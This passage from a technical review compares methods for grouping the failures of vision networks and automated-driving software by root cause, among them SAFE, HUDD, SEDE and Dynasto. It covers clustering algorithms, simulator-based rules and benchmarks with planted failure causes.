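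A common alternative is UMAP, which links each failure to its near neighbours and then arranges the failures in a few dimensions so that linked ones stay close together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues prefer it because it can unroll a curved arrangement, whereas PCA can only project the data onto flat axes. But UMAP scales distances according to how crowded each region is, so a sparse group and a crowded one can come out equally tight. Attaoui and colleagues call this loss of density UMAP's main limitation in their 2023 comparison of pipelines. The loss matters if the next step defines clusters by density, as SAFE's does. SAFE's designers found that PCA and UMAP gave clusters of similar quality, and chose PCA because it was much faster.

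### DBSCAN and its two settings

SAFE groups the shortened lists with DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats crowded regions as clusters. DBSCAN has two settings, a distance ε and a minimum count, MinPts. A core point has at least MinPts failures within ε, counting itself. A border point has fewer but lies within ε of a core point. Any other failure is a noise point.

Suppose DBSCAN is run on nine failures, placed along a ruler at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12 and 16 cm, with ε at 1 cm and MinPts at 3. The failures at 1, 2, 3 and 11 are core points because each has a neighbour on both sides. Those at 0, 4, 10 and 12 are border points because each has only one neighbour, which is a core point. The failure at 16 is noise. DBSCAN joins core points that lie within ε of each other and adds their border points, which gives two clusters, 0 to 4 and 10 to 12.

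The marks at 0 and 4 end up in the same cluster although they are four times ε apart, because a chain of neighbours connects them. This lets DBSCAN find long or curved clusters that HUDD's algorithm would tend to split. It can also make premise B false. If the failures range gradually from a slightly turned head to a fully turned one, a chain can join the two ends even if the network fails for different reasons at each end.

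SAFE chooses both settings automatically. For ε, it measures the distance from each failure to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and takes the value at which the curve turns sharply upwards. On the ruler the distances are eight 1s and a 4, so ε is 1. SAFE then runs DBSCAN with different values of MinPts and keeps the result with the highest silhouette index. For a single failure the index is

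s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The mark at 11 has a = 1 and b = 9, so it scores 0.89. The mark at 4 has a = 2.5 and b = 7, so it scores 0.64, mainly because its cluster is longer. The index favours compact, round clusters, which is awkward for a method that adopted DBSCAN in order to find clusters of any shape.

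MinPts also determines whether a rare hazard appears in the clusters that SAFE gives the engineer, because SAFE leaves out noise points. With MinPts at 4, every mark on the ruler would be noise. Attaoui and colleagues show a cluster of ten images in which the eye is in an unusual position. All ten would have been noise if MinPts had been above 10, which the researchers consider unlikely because SAFE derives the setting from the data. For the head-pose network, SAFE set MinPts to 9.

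DBSCAN uses a single ε, which may not suit both crowded and sparse clusters. Suppose a longer ruler has three more marks, at 100, 107 and 114. With ε at 1, DBSCAN treats them as noise. With ε at 7, it groups them into a cluster but merges the first two clusters, which are only 6 cm apart. No single ε gives three clusters. HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN, gradually shrinks ε, records when each cluster splits or dissolves, and keeps the clusters that persist longest, so it can find crowded and sparse clusters in the same data. Persistence still depends only on how the failures are spaced, so HDBSCAN supports premise C no more directly than DBSCAN does.

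### SAFE's clusters compared with HUDD's

Attaoui and colleagues ran SAFE on the six networks from the HUDD study and repeated the checks against simulator settings. SAFE's results for the first three networks below are medians over ten trainings. HUDD ran only once on each network because computing its distances took so long.

| Network's task | Clusters, SAFE / HUDD | Clusters with a setting whose variance falls by at least 90% | Clusters that match an unsafe value | Unsafe values covered by some cluster |
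|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 25 / 16 | 100% / 93% | 86% / 86% | 92% / 71% |
| Open or closed eyes | 26 / 14 | 100% / 29% | 100% / 57% | 64% / 50% |
| Head pose | 24 / 17 | 90% / 82% | 90% / 88% | 80% / 60% |
| Face landmarks | 64 / 71 | 90% / 85% | Not assessed | Not assessed |

SAFE matches or beats HUDD throughout the table, but part of the advantage may come from the clustering algorithm. SAFE made more clusters for the first three networks, and smaller clusters tend to be tighter and to cover more values together. DBSCAN can also set aside failures that don't fit a cluster as noise, whereas HUDD has to assign every failure to a cluster. Because SAFE changed both the representation and the algorithm, the comparison can't show that appearance is a better representation than heatmaps.

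The network for open and closed eyes is another example of how a shared setting need not be a cause. In one example run, SAFE's clusters covered 10 of the 14 unsafe values and HUDD's covered 7. Two of the three extra values are boundaries between gaze directions, which should matter little when deciding whether an eye is open. Both methods covered all the values for the settings that Attaoui and colleagues consider relevant to this network.

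On real photographs, SAFE produced a median of 2 clusters for the network that detects eyeglasses, compared with 14 for HUDD. Attaoui and colleagues treat fewer clusters as less work for the engineer because they assume, based on a small user study, that looking at five images per cluster is enough. But two clusters from about 820 failures could be just people with glasses and people without.

For the gaze network, extracting features took about 3 minutes and 74 megabytes of memory, while generating heatmaps took 65 minutes and almost 79 gigabytes. SAFE took less than 4 minutes for each of the six networks, and HUDD took at least 16 minutes.

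### Two networks that fail on the same images

SAFE's clusters depend on the network being analyzed only through the list of images on which it fails. Suppose two gaze networks fail on the same 1,000 images, all of heads turned to one side. The first network's training set had no such images, and the second's had plenty, but with wrong labels. SAFE computes the same features and returns the same clusters for both, even though the first network needs new training images and the second needs corrected labels.

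Whether this is an objection depends on the meaning of "cause". In their 2023 comparison, Attaoui and colleagues say they look for root causes in terms of characteristics of the input images. In that sense, the two networks share a root cause, which is the failure scenario of a turned head. Under the definition by removal, their root causes differ, and no method that uses only the images could distinguish them. SAFE's designers acknowledge that it has no mechanism for determining the underlying cause of the failures it groups.

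Real networks fail on the same inputs surprisingly often. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten very different classifiers to identify land cover from the light spectrum of each pixel in a farmland scene. All ten got the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels wrong in all five training runs. In the run the team examined most closely, 83% of the wrong answers on shared errors mistook one particular class for one other. The team traces this confusion to an ambiguity in the spectra that none of the classifiers resolves. The cause here is in the inputs, so comparing inputs is a sensible way to find it.

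*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 photographs of skin, taken through a magnifier, that every tested model misclassified. Chance would produce about 0 to 3. The chance figure assumes that all images are equally hard, so the result shows that some are harder than others but not why. The paper lists the images themselves, biases from training, and shared data or architectures as possible reasons.

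Similar behaviour can also hide different mechanisms. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several architectures to predict human ratings of an image's authenticity. Some predicted the ratings about equally well, but their heatmaps generally agreed only weakly on which parts of the image mattered. Either the networks relied on different cues or the heatmaps were unreliable, and in both cases one could not infer the mechanism from the behaviour.

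### Adding the true and predicted labels

One way to make the clusters depend on the tested network is to include its answers. Aghababaeyan and colleagues add two numbers to the 512 VGG-16 features of each image: its true class and the class that the tested network chose. They then apply UMAP and HDBSCAN. The two gaze networks would now get different clusters if they made different mistakes on the turned heads, but still get identical clusters if they chose the same wrong classes.

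The labels can also dominate the distance between two inputs. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and the classes are numbered from 0 to 9, the difference between two labels can outweigh the differences in dozens of features. The numbering also creates meaningless distances. For example, a handwritten 3 looks more like an 8 than a 4, but its label is closer to 4.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found between 85 and 187 clusters in six combinations of network and dataset, each with ten classes. Ten classes give 90 possible pairs of a true class and a wrong answer. One might expect such counts if most clusters followed the pairs and the larger pairs split further, but only a table of clusters against pairs could confirm this. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) skips clustering and defines a type of fault as such a pair, for example a 7 that the network reads as a 1. If the clusters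 mostly follow the pairs, they add little to a count of errors by pair. A pair can also contain several causes, which violates premise B, and blur can produce errors in many pairs, which violates premise A.

To check their clusters, Aghababaeyan and colleagues plotted the feature values of each cluster's members and found common patterns. Such patterns were to be expected because the clustering had used the same features. The team concluded only that the shared features were potential causes, and tested the clusters further by retraining. *CAFD* (2026), a testing method that estimates faults in the same way, makes the much stronger claim that each cluster has its own root cause, and cites the plots as evidence.

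### Finding unsafe conditions without a mechanism

The best argument for comparing appearance is that engineers can often do the safety analysis required by road-vehicle standards without knowing the mechanism behind a failure. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a network that checks whether a car seat is occupied. If one cluster shows child seats with a bag in them, an engineer can judge how often that happens and how much harm an error would do. A false alarm about a bag is a nuisance, but a system that misreads a driver's gaze may not notice that the driver has stopped watching the road. The engineer can then add a radar sensor for the seat, or a second camera that sees the eye hidden when the driver's head is turned. Either remedy would help whether the flaw was in the training images, the labels or the architecture.

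Retraining depends more on the cause, and the SAFE paper recommends trial and error. The engineer looks through the clusters for obvious problems such as a missing class, then retrains on similar images and changes the architecture if accuracy doesn't improve enough.

To establish an unsafe condition, the engineer needs to see successes as well as a cluster of failures. If a cluster consists of dark images, the network may still handle most dark images correctly, and something else may distinguish the ones it gets wrong. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which groups the failures of language models with HDBSCAN, pairs failures at the edge of each cluster with the most similar inputs that the model handled correctly. It uses the contrast to describe the limits of each weakness.

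### Vision-language features

Much of the newer work replaces VGG-16 with networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, which gives similar lists of numbers to an image and a description that fits it. *HiBug2* (2025) and *CB-SLICE* (2026) review several methods that look for groups of errors in CLIP's features and then describe each group. The descriptions make the groups easier to interpret, but the thought experiment still applies because the features still come from a separate network.

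Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested this approach in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). They extracted image features with a CLIP-type network, applied UMAP and HDBSCAN, and had GPT-5 mini describe each cluster in five words. They clustered correct and incorrect answers together so they could calculate each cluster's accuracy. In photographs of 93 dog breeds, the features mainly reflected breed, even without added labels. They therefore subtracted each breed's average features from those of its images, the opposite of what Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. Removing class information makes sense when looking for causes that affect many classes, such as bad weather, but it could hide confusion between two similar breeds.

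The subtraction worked in that the clusters then showed settings such as snow, grass or furniture, but HDBSCAN left 53% of the dog images outside every cluster. The classifier did worst on a cluster that GPT-5 mini described as cluttered and blurred, with 71% accuracy against 90% overall. That cluster has only 14 images, and the classifier got four of them wrong. Even if the true error rate were 10%, four or more errors in 14 images would happen about 4% of the time, and there were nine clusters in which it could happen.

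In a second test, the team distorted every dog image with artificial snow, rain, motion blur or one of two kinds of blackout. The method found three clusters instead of five: snow with rain, blur with one of the blackouts, and the other blackout alone. On military vehicles cut from three videos, the clusters largely followed the source video. The silhouette index was 0.87 for the merged distortions and 0.83 for the videos, but only 0.67 for the more informative clusters of undistorted dogs. A method that chooses its settings by this index, as SAFE does, may therefore select a grouping that reveals less about causes.

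Generated explanations add another source of error. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) groups the errors of object detectors by features of the detected area and its surroundings, then uses language and vision-language models to explain each group. One explanation was that a dog detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely they hid part of the dog. Six specialists in driver assistance and automated driving tried the tool and liked it overall, though two found that its explanations could be superficial. One of them also noticed a dense group of errors involving horses that HDBSCAN had missed.

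Some recent methods no longer group failures by appearance alone. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses a vision-language model to propose a cause for each robot failure it views, and a language model to group the proposed causes. This could bring together failures that look different, as long as the proposed causes are right. *CB-SLICE* groups errors by the concept scores that the tested network itself used to reach its decision. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that scores concepts such as "striped" or "winged" before giving an answer.

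## Similarity of circumstances: simulator parameters and driving traces

A cluster of photographs can show an engineer that turned heads cause failures, but not the angle at which the failures start. An engineer can find that angle from a simulator's recorded settings. For a simulated drive, the settings include speeds and starting positions, and there is usually also a trace, which records each vehicle's position and movement step by step. An engineer can describe a group of failures by ranges of settings, generate new cases within those ranges, and check whether the system fails on them too.

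Failures with similar simulator settings or driving traces may share a scenario, such as another car cutting in ahead, or a behaviour, such as not braking. Even failures that share both can come from different defects. A car that doesn't brake for a vehicle cutting in may have estimated the distance wrongly, or it may have estimated the distance correctly but planned its response too late, and these defects need different repairs.

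### SEDE: from photographs to simulator settings

Real photographs have no simulator settings. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, introduced SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs) to find settings that reproduce failures on real photographs. They tested it on three networks for IEE, two that classify head pose and one that locates facial landmarks. All three were trained first on simulated faces and then on a mixture of simulated and real ones.

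SEDE first runs HUDD on the failing photographs, which gave 31 clusters across the three networks. It assumes that the photographs in a cluster fail for the same reason, so it takes premise B for granted.

For each cluster, SEDE then looks for settings that produce similar images. It uses genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate settings, combine and alter them at random, and retain the better ones. To judge a candidate, SEDE renders the image, runs the network on it and computes a heatmap. The image belongs to the cluster if its heatmap is no farther from the most central photograph's than that of the cluster's farthest member. SEDE runs three searches in turn:

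- It looks for 25 images that belong to the cluster and differ as much as possible in their settings.
- Near each of these, it looks for an image in the cluster on which the network fails.
- Near each failing image, it looks for one that the network gets right.

The variety in the first search helps prevent accidental resemblances. Without it, a genetic algorithm can get stuck and produce, for example, only blue-eyed faces turned by 45 degrees, even though eye colour has no effect on the network.

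In the third step, a rule-learning algorithm called PART finds ranges of settings that separate the failing images from the correct ones. Under the rules from one example, the network fails if the head turns by more than about 50 degrees, or if it turns by more than about 13 degrees and tilts by more than 60. PART leaves out settings whose range is the same in both sets of images. SEDE puts them back, using the smallest and largest values among the failing images as limits. In the example, this adds the condition that the face points upwards.

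In the final rule, PART's conditions come from comparing the failures with images that the network classified correctly, while the added ranges describe only the failures and so may reflect a coincidence. The ranges could also make the rule too narrow, which would lead an engineer using it to underestimate how often drivers meet the hazard.

The fourth step uses the rules to generate new images for retraining.

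### How well the rules predict new failures

SEDE produced rules for 26 of the 31 clusters. For four of the others, the search found no simulated images that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found none on which the network failed, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator can't render. Fahmy and colleagues tested each rule on 500 new simulated images that matched it.

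| Network | Clusters | Clusters with a rule | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images that match a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 10 | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 11 | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Face landmarks | 10 | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, the network was significantly less accurate on matching images than on random ones, and for the best rule accuracy fell from 87% to 6%. Many of the other rules were much weaker predictors, and for 11 of the 17 head-pose rules the network still got most of the matching images right. These rules identify conditions where failure is more likely, but meeting them is not enough to cause a failure.

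The landmark results are harder to interpret. The landmark network failed on 57% of random simulated images but only 20% of real photographs, so some of the failures its rules predict may come from unrealistic faces rather than from what caused the failures in the photographs. Its clusters are also loose, with radii from 27 to 75, while the median distance from a cluster's centre to an arbitrary failing image ranges from 42 to 74. Some clusters may therefore include many unrelated failures.

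The team compared each rule with random images but not with the other clusters' rules. If two clusters both had the rule "head turned by more than 50 degrees", both would pass. The test is evidence that the images within most clusters share a failure scenario, but it doesn't show whether each cluster has its own defect.

The team retrained each network on new images from all its clusters at once. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 4.5 to 18.7 percentage points, more than with images selected by HUDD or at random, so the rules are clearly a good source of training data. Because the clusters were used together, though, the results don't settle whether they are separate problems.

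### Measuring the distance between two drives

A drive is harder to summarise than an image because it unfolds over time and the vehicles may react to each other. In *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) argue that the distance between two lists of simulator settings gives no meaningful information about how the drives will turn out, so they compare what happened during the drives instead.

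Their measure is dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of two recordings until they line up as well as possible and then adds up the remaining differences. Suppose one car's speed is 20, 20, 10 and 0 over four steps, and another's is 20, 10, 0 and 0. The distance is zero, because the cars brake in the same way, one step apart. This is useful if the timing is incidental, but if the defect is that the first car brakes too late, comparing speeds this way removes the evidence for it.

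Schütt and colleagues simulated about 400 versions of a right turn across a pedestrian's path and clustered them with DBSCAN. When they compared the drives by how the distance between car and pedestrian changed, they got two clusters, of high and low danger. Comparing the same drives by a worst-case estimate of the time to collision gave a third cluster, of medium danger.

They also simulated about 300 meetings between two cars at a T-junction. The crashes formed their own cluster because the simulation stops at a crash, which cuts the recording short. This cluster includes crashes caused by either car, so although they all share an outcome, the tested car may have done nothing wrong in some of them.

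### Removing duplicate violations

*SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that generates traffic to test Baidu's Apollo driving software. The tool looks for collisions, speeding, slow lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking, and clusters these violations with DBSCAN to remove duplicates. It describes a collision by eight features at the moment of impact: the tested car's location, speed and heading, the side of the car that was hit, and the type, size, speed and heading of the other road user. For other violations, it uses the car's location, speed and heading, and the violation's duration and size.

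On average, this reduced 1,368 violations to 1,026. It removed 41% of the slow lane changes but only 6% of the collisions, 25 out of 411. Location may explain part of the difference. If Apollo makes the same mistake at two junctions a kilometre apart, the collisions will probably count as two separate violations.

One of the team's own examples shows another way to overcount. Apollo fails to predict that a truck will cross a junction, brakes abruptly, and stops in the truck's path. scenoRITA reports a hard-braking violation and a collision. Almanee and colleagues trace both to the planning software's inability to react when another road user suddenly changes behaviour. But the two can't count as duplicates because they are different kinds of violation, so the example contradicts premise A.

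Three of the researchers checked the clusters from 18 of the 45 experiments by hand. They compared the features DBSCAN had used, such as the location and the other vehicle's type, and replayed the drives to see whether the violations looked alike. The check confirms that the software grouped similar events as intended. It is evidence that violations in a cluster share a scenario, defined narrowly enough to include the location, but it does not test whether they share a defect.

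### Dynasto: positions first, then events

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) treats removing duplicates and searching for patterns as separate tasks. The team tested two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway against an adversary, a car trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards) to provoke crashes. They kept only crashes in which the adversary had left the tested car enough room to react.

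To remove duplicates, Dynasto describes each crash by a list of 24 numbers, which give the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight steps. It counts two crashes as duplicates if the straight-line distance between their lists is below a threshold. The team set this threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. About 200 crashes per controller remained.

These numbers are sensitive to small differences in the cars' paths, so Dynasto looks for patterns by giving each step of a drive a code for what happened. For example, the code is 6 if the adversary cuts in ahead, 7 if it slows down ahead in the same lane, 1 if the tested car changes lane into the adversary's side, 999 for a collision, and 0 if nothing notable happens. The distance between two drives is the Levenshtein distance between their lists of codes, which is the smallest number of insertions,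 deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other.

Dynasto links each crash to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer crashes. The Leiden algorithm then assigns every crash to a group, favouring groups with many strong links inside and few to the outside. This leaves engineers no noise points to deal with, but it can hide an unusual crash among more common ones. Dynasto produced about 12 groups per controller.

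### Four crashes grouped in different ways

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in a small invented example that uses Dynasto's codes.

| Crash | Starting gap | Speed | What happens | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 35 m | 21 m/s | The other car cuts in and slows down, and the tested car hits it from behind | 0, 6, 0, 7, 999 |
| X | 75 m | 29 m/s | The same | 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 999 |
| Y | 40 m | 21 m/s | The tested car changes lane into the other car's side | 0, 0, 0, 1, 999 |
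| Z | 80 m | 20 m/s | The same as W, but later in the drive | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 7, 999 |

Suppose the simulator allows gaps of 30 to 80 metres and speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, and an engineer rescales both to run from 0 to 1. W becomes (0.1, 0.1) and X becomes (0.9, 0.9), so they are

√(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13

apart, which is almost as far as two drives can be. W and Y are only 0.1 apart. If the engineer links crashes closer than 0.5, there are three groups: W with Y, X alone, and Z alone.

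As event sequences, W and X differ by one inserted 0. Linking crashes whose sequences differ by at most one edit again gives three groups, but now W is with X, and Y and Z are each alone. An engineer who compared only the number of groups would think that the two methods agreed.

If the engineer deletes the zeros and compares only the order of events, W, X and Z all become 6, 7, 999, and there are two groups. This grouping is probably the closest to how a person would sort the crashes.

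Dynasto keeps the zeros, so W is closer to Y, a crash with different events, than to Z, a crash with the same events. Turning W into Y takes two substitutions, but turning W into Z takes four insertions because Z has four more uneventful steps at the start. Humeniuk and colleagues set the strength of a link at 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance, so a link between W and Y would have a strength of 1/3 and one between W and Z only 1/5. They say that similarity depends on how many high-level events differ, but with this encoding it also depends on how long the cars drove before anything happened.

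Tuning may limit the damage, because the team adjusted the settings until Leiden's groups agreed with about 100 scenarios they had labelled and sorted into seven groups. They then watched videos from the final groups and found recognisable patterns, such as not braking when the car ahead slows, or copying the adversary's lane change too closely. This is evidence that the failures within each group they watched share a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that 12 is the right number of groups. The researchers also sort the main patterns into two categories, unsafe sideways manoeuvres and failures to adjust speed, and either level of detail could be useful.

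Even W, X and Z could have different defects. In its evaluation, *ROCAS* (2024) sorts 144 accidents from two driving systems into 12 types by the system's behaviour, the consequences and the driving situation, but counts a diagnosis as correct only if it finds the misconfiguration responsible. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) tests whether the method for combining sensor data caused a crash by replacing that method, rather than relying on how the crash looks.

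### Eigenfailures of a commercial truck planner

A group of failures can also share the disturbance that caused them. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scenario where a vehicle cuts in front of it. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 simulated drives, but errors chosen by an adversary trained with reinforcement learning caused a collision in about 95% of drives.

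The team took 300 of these failures and represented each by its sequence of position errors rather than the truck's motion. They reduced the sequences with PCA, the method SAFE uses for image features, and grouped them into three clusters with K-means. K-means places a chosen number of centres, assigns each failure to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its failures, and repeats. The team then reversed the PCA to turn each cluster into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an eigenfailure.

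Warner and colleagues replayed the eigenfailures in the original scenario and in similar ones, and the truck crashed every time. This is a better check than inspecting the members of a cluster, because it shows that the common pattern is enough to cause a collision. It is weaker evidence that the three patterns are distinct. The adversary also caused a collision in all 200 drives in which the team moved the cut-in point by 5 metres, so errors of this kind easily produce crashes. To show that the patterns reflect three separate weaknesses, one could look for a change to the planner that prevents the crashes from one pattern but not those from the others.

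The clusters also omit much of the detail, since the first three principal components account for only 40% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance reflects the adversary's habits. For example, it had learned to add unnecessary rightward errors before the leftward error needed to cause the collision. All 300 failures came from this single trained adversary, so the three clusters represent at best the ways it made the truck crash. The planner may have other weaknesses that the adversary never exploited.

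The planner may not have caused every collision. Using a second search method, Warner and colleagues found nine collisions in 300 drives. Avoiding four of them would have required the truck to brake harder than it can, so the researchers attribute only the other five to the planner.

*Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (2017) gives a similar example from aviation. It uses a decision tree to separate 863 simulated near mid-air collisions from 9,137 other encounters, based on 77 quantities recorded every second for 50 seconds. Six of the tree's 16 categories contain near-collisions. In one of these, an aircraft's vertical speed changes sharply just before the near-collision. Pilots take five seconds to respond, so probably no reasonable warning system could have helped. The category is a clear failure scenario, but there is no defect behind it for a developer to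 find.

### Agents that learn by trial and error or by imitation

Researchers have applied the same ideas to agents that park cars, walk or move objects in simulation. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) clusters the paths that agents took when they failed, and shows two examples from different clusters for each task. The two parking failures are clearly different behaviours, since the car runs out of time before it reaches the right angle in one and hits a neighbouring vehicle in the other. In the walking examples, a simulated humanoid falls after about 70 steps in one, and in the other it partly recovers at around step 120 and falls at about step 200. Both falls could come from the same weakness in its balance.

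*DISEIL* (2026) studies robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. In a task where an arm pushes a block into position, the paper groups failures by geometry alone and finds three patterns: the block reaches the goal almost upside down, the arm never makes proper contact, or the arm abandons the block partway. The paper warns that three is not the number of failure modes in the task. It uses the groups to decide which demonstration to request next, and a rough division may be enough for that.

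*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) takes an approach closer to SEDE's, learning readable rules for when agents fail at two standard control tasks. Such rules may describe the task more than the agent. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), agents trained with different algorithms failed in similar regions of the same environment, although each also had scattered failures elsewhere. A cluster covering a shared region is a real failure scenario, but the agents' failures there need not come from the same learned flaw.

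Deployed robots have no simulator settings, so *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* works from recordings made before and after each failure. It groups proposed causes rather than circumstances, and reports how common each group is. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups agents' failures by diagnosed cause and writes a description of each group. A failure can match no description or several, which suits failures with more than one cause. *ProbeAgent* accepts a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside the group, then tests the descriptions on held-out failures. The test can show that a description applies consistently, but not that the diagnosis is correct.

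Changing the agent provides more direct evidence. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) uses an agent's internal activity to group its paths as it drives an underpowered car up a hill. In one cluster, the agent switches between behaviours for no obvious reason during part of the path, and the paper suggests that it has misunderstood the environment there. The researchers tested this by changing the agent's behaviour only in that region, and found that the switching had led to a worse result. This links a cluster to a fault in the agent itself, though the task was simple enough for the researchers to know what the agent should have done.

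## Recovery of known causes: tests with planted failures

Nobody has a full list of the reasons why a real network fails, so the checks on HUDD and SAFE relied on simulator settings and on guesses about unsafe values. Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the failures themselves. If they blur 80 pictures that a network had classified correctly, and it then gets all 80 wrong, they know that blur caused the failures. They can mix these pictures with others that fail because of darkness or a face mask, cluster them all, and compare the clusters with the causes they planted. The blurred pictures should end up together if premise A holds, and their cluster should contain little else if premise B holds.

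### A comparison of 99 pipelines

In their 2023 comparison, Attaoui and colleagues tested 99 pipelines this way. Eight of the eleven representations came from four networks pretrained on ImageNet (VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and Xception), each used with and without fine-tuning (further training on images from the task). Two more were heatmaps, one from the internal layer that HUDD selects and one of the input pixels. The last came from autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. The team tried each representation with PCA, with UMAP and with no dimensionality reduction, and clustered each result with K-means, DBSCAN and HDBSCAN. They left out HUDD's own hierarchical clustering because it had scored much worse on the silhouette index in a trial with head-pose failures.

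The pipelines sorted the failures of six driving-related networks. The familiar networks for gaze, drowsiness and head pose work on simulated images, as does a fourth that detects unattended children on the back seat. The other two work on real road images, one predicting the steering angle and the other locating cars.

The team planted nine kinds of cause. All six networks received images with noise, blur, darkness or scaling, which shrinks the picture and surrounds it with black, as a misconfigured camera might. The head-pose network also received images of faces partly covered by a mask, a hand, sunglasses or eyeglasses. The child-detection network also received images of seats holding an everyday object that never appeared in training, such as a washing machine. Each combination of network and cause counts as one failure scenario, for a total of 29. All scenarios for a given network had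 the same number of images, between 20 and 90, and the team added an equal number of ordinary failures.

They altered only images that the network had handled correctly. Otherwise, the network might have failed on a blurred image for some other reason, and the label "blur" would have been wrong.

### Purity, coverage and redundancy

Attaoui and colleagues scored the clusters with three measures:

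- The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that belong to one planted scenario.
- Coverage is the share of planted scenarios that at least one cluster captures. A cluster captures a scenario if at least 90% of its images belong to it.
- The redundancy ratio is the number of clusters divided by the number of scenarios they cover.

The redundancy ratio tests premise A, and purity tests premise B. To see why both are needed, suppose that of twelve failures, six are blurred, four are dark and two show a mask.

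| Grouping | Average purity | Coverage | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve together | 50% | 0 of 3 | Undefined |
| Blurred and masked together, dark apart | 87.5% | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| One cluster per cause | 100% | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Twelve clusters of one image | 100% | 3 of 3 | 4 |

The last grouping gets perfect purity and coverage even though it groups nothing together. Only the redundancy ratio distinguishes it from the correct answer.

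Another weakness of average purity is that it gives every cluster the same weight. If ten clusters of two images each are pure and one cluster of 80 is half blurred and half dark, the average purity is 95%, even though four-fifths of the images are in a cluster that mixes two causes. Noise points don't lower the score either, since purity is calculated only from images inside clusters.

### Results when all causes are equally common

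The team recommends VGG-16 features without fine-tuning, followed by UMAP and DBSCAN. This pipeline averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage over the six networks. It missed one of the 29 scenarios, for the child-detection network.

| Pipeline (no fine-tuning) | Average purity | Clusters | Scenarios covered, of 29 | Redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 174 | 28 | 6.2 |
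| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 179 | 27 | 6.6 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 161 | 29 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 93.8% | 284 | 24 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 91.0% | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |

An engineer who opens one of the 174 clusters will usually find a single planted cause, which supports Premise B, at least for failure scenarios. Premise A does badly because the images of one cause end up in about six clusters. K-means splits causes much less but misses nine of them.

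On the head-pose failures, the recommended pipeline produced 77 clusters for eight planted scenarios. For every scenario, the team had picked ten images from each of nine head poses, which makes 72 combinations of pose and alteration. The extra clusters may have formed because the pipeline grouped images by pose as well as by alteration. A table of clusters against poses would show whether it did.

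Attaoui and colleagues don't consider the redundancy a serious problem. Their software turns each cluster into a short animation, and they assume that watching one takes no longer than looking at a single image. On that assumption, viewing 174 clusters instead of 1,990 planted images reduces the work by 91%. If an engineer looks at five images per cluster, as the same team recommends elsewhere, the total is up to 870 images and the reduction could be as low as 56%.

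UMAP made a large difference to coverage. The pipeline most like SAFE, with VGG-16, PCA and DBSCAN, had a purity of 87.7% but covered only 54.6% of the scenarios. Its PCA step kept only ten numbers per image, far fewer than SAFE keeps, so this isn't quite a fair test of SAFE. The team chose ten after a trial on the head-pose network.

The recommended pipeline did much worse with a fine-tuned VGG-16, falling to 40.4% purity and 16.7% coverage. The images used for fine-tuning contained none of the planted alterations, so the features came to describe what matters for the task, such as gaze direction. The researchers think the network lost more general features that would have revealed noise or an unfamiliar object.

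### Rare causes

In a real test set, some causes produce far more failures than others, and a dangerous cause may be rare. To study this, Attaoui and colleagues built ten new sets of failures for each network, with a random number of images for each cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the images in its set, the median share. They then ran the eight pipelines that had reached 90% purity or coverage in the first experiment.

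| Pipeline (no fine-tuning) | Purity, frequent / infrequent | Coverage, frequent / infrequent |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% / 94% | 100% / 85% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% / 91% | 99% / 82% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% / 87% | 98% / 71% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 96% / 70% | 87% / 46% |
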